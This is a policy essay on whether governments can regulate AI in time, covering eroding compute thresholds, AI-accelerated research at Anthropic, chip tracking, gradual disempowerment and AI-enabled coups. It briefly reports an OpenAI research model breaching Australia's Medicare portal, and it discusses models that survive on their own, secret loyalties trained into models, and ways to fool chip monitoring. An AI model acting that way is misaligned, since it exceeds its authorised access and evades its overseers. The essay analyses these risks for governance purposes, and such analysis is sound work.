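California and the European Union both use training compute to decide which models to regulate. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so each year a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, after *t* years the threshold is too high by a factor of *g*<sup>*t*</sup>.

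Suppose lawmakers want to cover every model at least as capable as one that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today, and a law with that threshold takes four years to enact. If the compute needed to reach that capability falls threefold a year, a developer could by then match the model with about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a factor of 81 below the threshold. If it falls sixfold a year, the developer would need only about 7.7 × 10<sup>22</sup>, a factor of 1,296 below, and in either case the law would not apply.

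The real rate is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A four-year delay is also shorter than the median for the historical cases, which was five and a half years even with the dates that made governments look quick. At the threefold rate, a delay of five and a half years gives a factor of 421.

However, a law can allow regulators to update a threshold without a new statute. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold and designate models that fall below it. If an agency resets a threshold every year, the error stays within a factor of three at the slower rate and six at the faster one. California's law is less flexible because the legislature has to adopt the updates that a state department recommends each year.

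Legislatures can also act quickly. In March 1933, the US Congress took one day to pass a law under which closed banks could reopen only with the government's permission. In March 2020, Britain's Parliament passed its main coronavirus law in less than a week. But both laws responded to an emergency that everyone could see, and the banks in 1933 were too weak to resist. An AI law might have to pass before any disaster, over the objections of thriving companies.

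Lowering the threshold also makes it harder to enforce, because more developers fall above it. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 1,000, a developer could train an equally capable model in the same time with 100 chips instead of 100,000. That cut would take a little over six years if the compute needed fell threefold each year, and a little under four if it fell sixfold. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips from its electricity use alone, but 100 chips would fit in an ordinary office building.

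### Evidence that progress is speeding up

These calculations assume a constant rate of progress. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit whose staff have access to Anthropic's internal data, published the best evidence so far that the rate is rising. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

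The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also have to take much of the report on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers at METR and Anthropic were still very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

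Officials who watched only released products could easily have missed that AI progress was accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from public models alone could be explained by a sudden jump with one model and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

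Even Anthropic may have been late to recognise that it had reached one of its own risk thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in its amended share-sale filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

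If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities grow through both better methods and more training compute. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and compute is still growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total pace to double. If methods supplied two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

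Better methods come from researchers' work and the compute they use for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so effective work must rise by the square of the desired speed-up. To allow for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra assumes a two- to threefold speed-up in methods, which requires four to nine times as much work. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the rough estimate to ten times as much work. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

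The result depends heavily on the assumption that work and experiments matter equally. Under that assumption, researchers would need about 6 times as much effective work to improve methods two and a half times as fast. They would need less than 4 times as much if work counted for 70%, and about 21 times as much if it counted for 30%. The agreement with the staff's own figure is therefore only mild support, especially since people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

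More basically, the cause of the acceleration is uncertain. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody attributed that change to AI systems doing research. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models.

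METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025. Its reasons for thinking that AI assistance matters most now are redacted. The dispute matters little for how fast a law goes out of date this year, but a lot for what happens next. A new training method raises the pace of AI progress once, while AI that speeds up AI research could raise it repeatedly, because each better model would help build the next (recursive self-improvement).

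If efficiency gains came twice as fast, the compute needed would fall ninefold each year instead of threefold, and a four-year delay would leave the threshold off by a factor of 6,561. This is an illustration, because METR measured performance on benchmarks and not the compute needed to reach it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded from the study that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he only moderately raised his estimate of the chance of a self-sustaining explosion in capabilities. A shortage of compute for experiments could still slow the process later.

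### Whether slow adoption gives governments time

A new capability may not affect many people until businesses and public services use it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products each move at their own speed. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. On this view, laws that lag behind the latest model may still arrive well before most of its effects.

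According to a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend new scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose safety laws they see as overly aggressive, such as the vetoed California bill SB 1047. The review adds that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

The economic evidence of 2026 mostly fits Kapoor and Narayanan's account. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they welcome the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that GDP growth had so far been average and US unemployment was below 5%. Governments probably have time to write rules for AI in hiring, lending and medicine, because hospitals and banks change slowly.

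The same essay concedes that slow adoption gives no protection against deliberate misuse, since an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using a new model. Slow adoption also does little to prevent accidents inside an AI company. The OpenAI model that entered Australia's Medicare portal was a research model, so the breach did not depend on businesses adopting it. Nor would slow adoption in the wider economy hold back automated AI research, which needs adoption by only one organisation, whose staff are unusually eager to use the product. Misuse, accidents and automated research seem the most likely ways for AI to cause a catastrophe.

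How much AI can do in research remains uncertain. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. But they see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. METR's evidence, as Lorica notes, comes largely from tasks with clear answers, so a model could double its score on such tests without becoming nearly twice as useful to a scientist who has to choose what to study.

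In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended comparing AI with normal technology "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. This position is reasonable but gives governments little guidance about when to act. If officials wait until they're sure the pattern has broken, they will begin the slow work of passing and enforcing a law when the technology is moving fastest.

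Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to use the time to make society better at withstanding attacks, whatever their source. This includes helping schools, hospitals and power grids find and repair weaknesses to cyberattacks, and guarding against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They point out that software tools, many of which anyone can download, have found security flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Defenders used these tools too, and had the advantage of better access to their own systems.

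Resilience also has a political advantage, because it does not require a government to defeat AI companies. However, it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work. Olson's problem applies here too. Everyone gains a little from a safer power grid, so few people lobby for one. Resilience also works best against attacks that resemble known ones, and would be much less useful against an AI system that was more capable than the defenders and kept looking for gaps.

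### Steps that governments cannot reverse

Governments can usually break up a company later, because its factories, offices and managers stay where officials can find them. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, asks whether governments that decided to restrain AI would still be able to. His test case is an international agreement that bans training above a compute threshold. Governments would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as factories made them, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and check one another's compliance. Existing models that were not dangerous could stay in use.

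Barnett describes fifteen developments that could defeat this plan, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in controlling hardware | Ways to fool chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | None |
| Erosion of training thresholds | None | Training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research | Algorithmic progress; new methods, including running models for longer |
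| Dangerous models | None | None | Development; public release or theft; release of models that can survive on their own |
| Loss of political support | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence | Dependence on AI; changes in world politics | None |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the reasons behind the most severe ones are fairly strong. Nobody can make researchers around the world forget a more efficient training method. A leading open-weight model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and thousands of people may download it within days of its release. Even a developer that tried to delete an unreleased model could not prove to another country that no copy remained, since ordinary training creates many copies on different chips.

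Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett writes that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on only a few. A government might therefore be able to prevent the training of a dangerous model but have no practical way to stop people from using one that has already been trained. If that model could do AI research, its users might improve it without another huge training run.

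Barnett rates company influence as reversible, which fits the history of corporations. Standard Oil and AT&T both eventually lost their political protection. But a company can still do something irreversible before it loses its influence. Suppose AI companies block a law for four years, then obey every order from a newly elected government. If one of them published a dangerous model in the third year, they could not recall it. By contrast, tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades, but governments could still reduce smoking once they acted.

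The concentration of chip production still gave governments one major advantage in 2026. A few factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print circuits. Most existing AI computing power is also in a fairly small number of large data centres. Barnett thinks it would be much easier to track new chips than to find those already sold.

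Kapoor and Narayanan disagree that AI has a useful bottleneck. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force, even though the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The techniques for building AI are widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan think adversaries can match the leading models within months, and they expect export controls on chips to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most.

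The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Chips are a bottleneck for training the next generation of models, while Kapoor and Narayanan mainly describe access to the current one. Restricting chips does little about a model that anyone can already download, but it could do much more to prevent new models from being trained if the countries with the most advanced chip factories cooperated.

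The advantage may not last. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and governments begin to track new ones today. After three years, the untracked older chips would be at most an eighth of the total. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, each old chip could then do what takes 27 today. The untracked chips would be more dangerous than they are now, even though they would make up a smaller share of the world's computing power.

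Chip smuggling, ordinary chip sales to more countries and published research on training across scattered sites are already making later control of AI harder. No government has yet demonstrably lost the ability to restrain AI. Barnett admits that researchers do not know where the point of no return lies, and so recommends early action. The drawback of this caution is that almost any year could be the last safe one if nobody knows the limit. Early action is easier to justify for measures that impose little burden, such as reporting chip sales, than for an immediate ban on large training runs.

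### States that need their citizens less

Even a government that kept every technical means of control might lose its reasons to use them for the public. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxes on the use of AI, takes up the theory of gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues put forward in 2025. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers, soldiers and willing citizens.
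2. AI could gradually replace people in most of these roles, without any single dramatic step.
3. Organisations that relied on AI would then gain an advantage over those that kept relying on people.
4. Governments and companies would therefore have less reason to serve people, and people would have less power to make them.

According to this theory, most people could lose their influence over the owners of AI systems without anyone intending it. A company that replaces its staff with AI may only want lower costs, and a government that supports the company may want growth. People could lose this influence even if every AI system followed its owner's instructions.

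In fiscal year 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax about 11%. Some individual income tax falls on investments, but most of the 84% comes from work. If AI replaced enough workers to eliminate much of this revenue, the government would have to tax AI or its owners instead. It would then depend on a few companies that could each threaten the budget, rather than on millions of taxpayers who each contribute little. Parliament protected the East India Company's tea trade because the British government similarly depended on the company for revenue.

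In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare this future with the "resource curse" in some oil-dependent countries. A ruler who can pay the army and the civil service from oil revenue has less need for educated workers or broad public consent. Drago and Laine expect owners of highly capable AI to lose the incentive to invest in people for the same reason. *Position* raises the same concern and recommends that governments tax AI use before that incentive disappears.

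The comparison with oil has limits. *Position* wrongly lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Oman spent much of its oil revenue on schools, roads and hospitals after 1970, when its new ruler faced an armed rebellion. Norway was already a strong democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Oil revenue seems to do most harm where citizens had little power before the oil was found.

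Political scientists also disagree about how general the resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that countries did not become less democratic over the long run as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm to democracy appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to keep the profits. If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm depends largely on who receives the income. A state that owned the AI industry might resemble the oil states, while one that left the profits with private companies might face companies more powerful than itself.

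Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised a related fear in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). At its height, Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2% of the US economy. Amodei noted that the richest person alive had already passed that share, before most of AI's expected effect on the economy, and thought personal fortunes in the trillions were possible. He also argued that democracy depends partly on the economy needing the whole population, so the social contract behind it could fail if that need went away. Amodei has an interest in how people see the AI industry, though this warning reflects poorly on it.

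Large fortunes do not translate directly into political control, as the failures of AI money in the 2026 elections suggest. A donor worth a trillion dollars could spend a thousand times the $64 million that crypto companies lost on the Ohio Senate race and still have 94% of the fortune left, but advertisements beyond the first few might persuade nobody. The donor could gain more influence by owning the services that voters, newspapers and governments relied on.

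### Votes, laws and force

People who lose their jobs keep their votes, and those votes count equally whatever their skills. Most Americans over 65 do not work, yet politicians are wary of cutting Social Security, the largest federal programme, which mainly pays pensions to older people. Voters who lost their jobs to AI might also become much more interested in regulating it. On Culpepper's theory, this should weaken AI companies, since AI would become the issue that decided elections.

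Pensioners are an encouraging but incomplete example of the vote protecting people who do not work. Most worked before they retired, many own property, and they live in a society where other people still work, pay taxes and serve in the police. It is unclear how well the vote would protect them without these conditions. Acemoglu and Robinson argued in a 2000 paper that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century largely to avoid revolution. If people won their rights because rulers feared unrest, AI-run police and armies could remove one of the reasons for respecting them.

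Courts and laws provide some protection, because officials often obey a rule without calculating whether they could get away with breaking it. A constitution can also outlast the conditions that produced it. But judges depend on other people to carry out their rulings. The protection is therefore likely to be strong during a gradual change and weaker if a few people could use machines to control how the law is enforced.

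There is little direct evidence so far that states have become less dependent on their citizens. Governments still get most of their revenue from people, armies still need soldiers, and economic growth looked ordinary when Thompson wrote. Gradual disempowerment is a forecast of what would happen if AI replaced most human work. The mechanism is plausible, and waiting for complete proof would be a mistake, since people would have the least power to respond once the process was nearly finished. But the evidence for this forecast is much weaker than the evidence that AI development has sped up.

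AI could also strengthen the officials who regulate companies. Investigators took years to work through the millions of documents that tobacco companies had to hand over. A capable model could search a similar archive in days and flag statements that contradicted the company's public claims. A regulator with few engineers could use AI to test new models, read incident reports and draft replies to thousands of comments on a proposed rule. This would help address the shortage of expertise that has weakened regulation since the nineteenth century.

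Companies would have the same AI help as regulators, and might have it first. An AI company can use its newest model for months before officials see it, so a regulator with last year's model could fall further behind even as its own work improved. A legislature could reduce this gap by requiring developers to give the regulator secure access to their best internal models. Officials would then depend on a tool made by the company they were inspecting, and would need independent tests to check that it did not favour that company.

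### A state too strong for its society

A stronger state could regulate AI companies better, but it could also threaten everyone else. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, describes two ways advanced AI could push a country out of the "narrow corridor" where state and society balance each other's power. If companies and other private groups gained more from AI than governments did, the state could lose the ability to govern. If governments gained more, surveillance and automated administration could let them control people without much cooperation.

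Bullock and colleagues examine government offices, where many officials have some discretion, such as whether to grant a permit or overlook a minor offence. An AI system may apply rules more consistently than these officials and be less open to bribery. But it might also carry out an unjust order that some of them would have delayed, questioned or leaked. Replacing officials with AI, one office at a time, could therefore remove an unwritten check on government.

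AI could make mass surveillance cheaper and less dependent on people. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people and used well over 150,000 informers to watch a population of around 16 million. If a model could read and summarise one person's messages for a cent a day, watching 340 million people would cost about $1.2 billion a year, roughly 1% of what the United States spends on intelligence. That price is hypothetical, and legal limits would still apply, but a government would no longer need hundreds of thousands of people who might leak information or refuse to take part.

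Soldiers' refusal has sometimes decided whether a coup succeeded. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a leader with AI-controlled weapons and administration would need fewer willing people. They describe three dangers:

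- Officials could replace people with AI systems that were openly loyal to one leader.
- Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model that many institutions then used.
- A small group could keep the most capable models for itself and use them for planning, hacking or weapons design.

The second and third dangers could come from a company as easily as from a government. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers build AI to refuse illegal seizures of power, that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and that several branches of government have access to the best systems. These measures are useful, but the first could conflict with what a military customer wants. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, two of the capabilities that would matter most in a coup.

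No known coup has depended on AI to replace the people who would otherwise have had to take part, so AI-enabled coups are still a prediction. In Anthropic's case, courts could still block much of the government's punishment because the people running agencies in 2026 obeyed judges.

Attempts to restrain AI could also increase the state's power. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government action extraordinary to the extent that it is based on harm that has not happened yet, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They fear that restrictions on AI models would spread to published research and the movement of scientists. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those limits.

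This is a good reason to be careful about how governments restrain AI, but it doesn't rule out restraint. Drug licensing also acts before anyone has been hurt, yet Congress created it by ordinary legislation, and companies can challenge the agency in court. A law could set up chip tracking in a similar way, limiting inspectors to large data centres and banning them from reading users' conversations. Barnett's plan would also have rival countries inspect one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their nuclear arms treaties. That would make it harder for one government to use the system as cover for building its own secret AI, though it would do much less to protect citizens from a government that every other country considered compliant.
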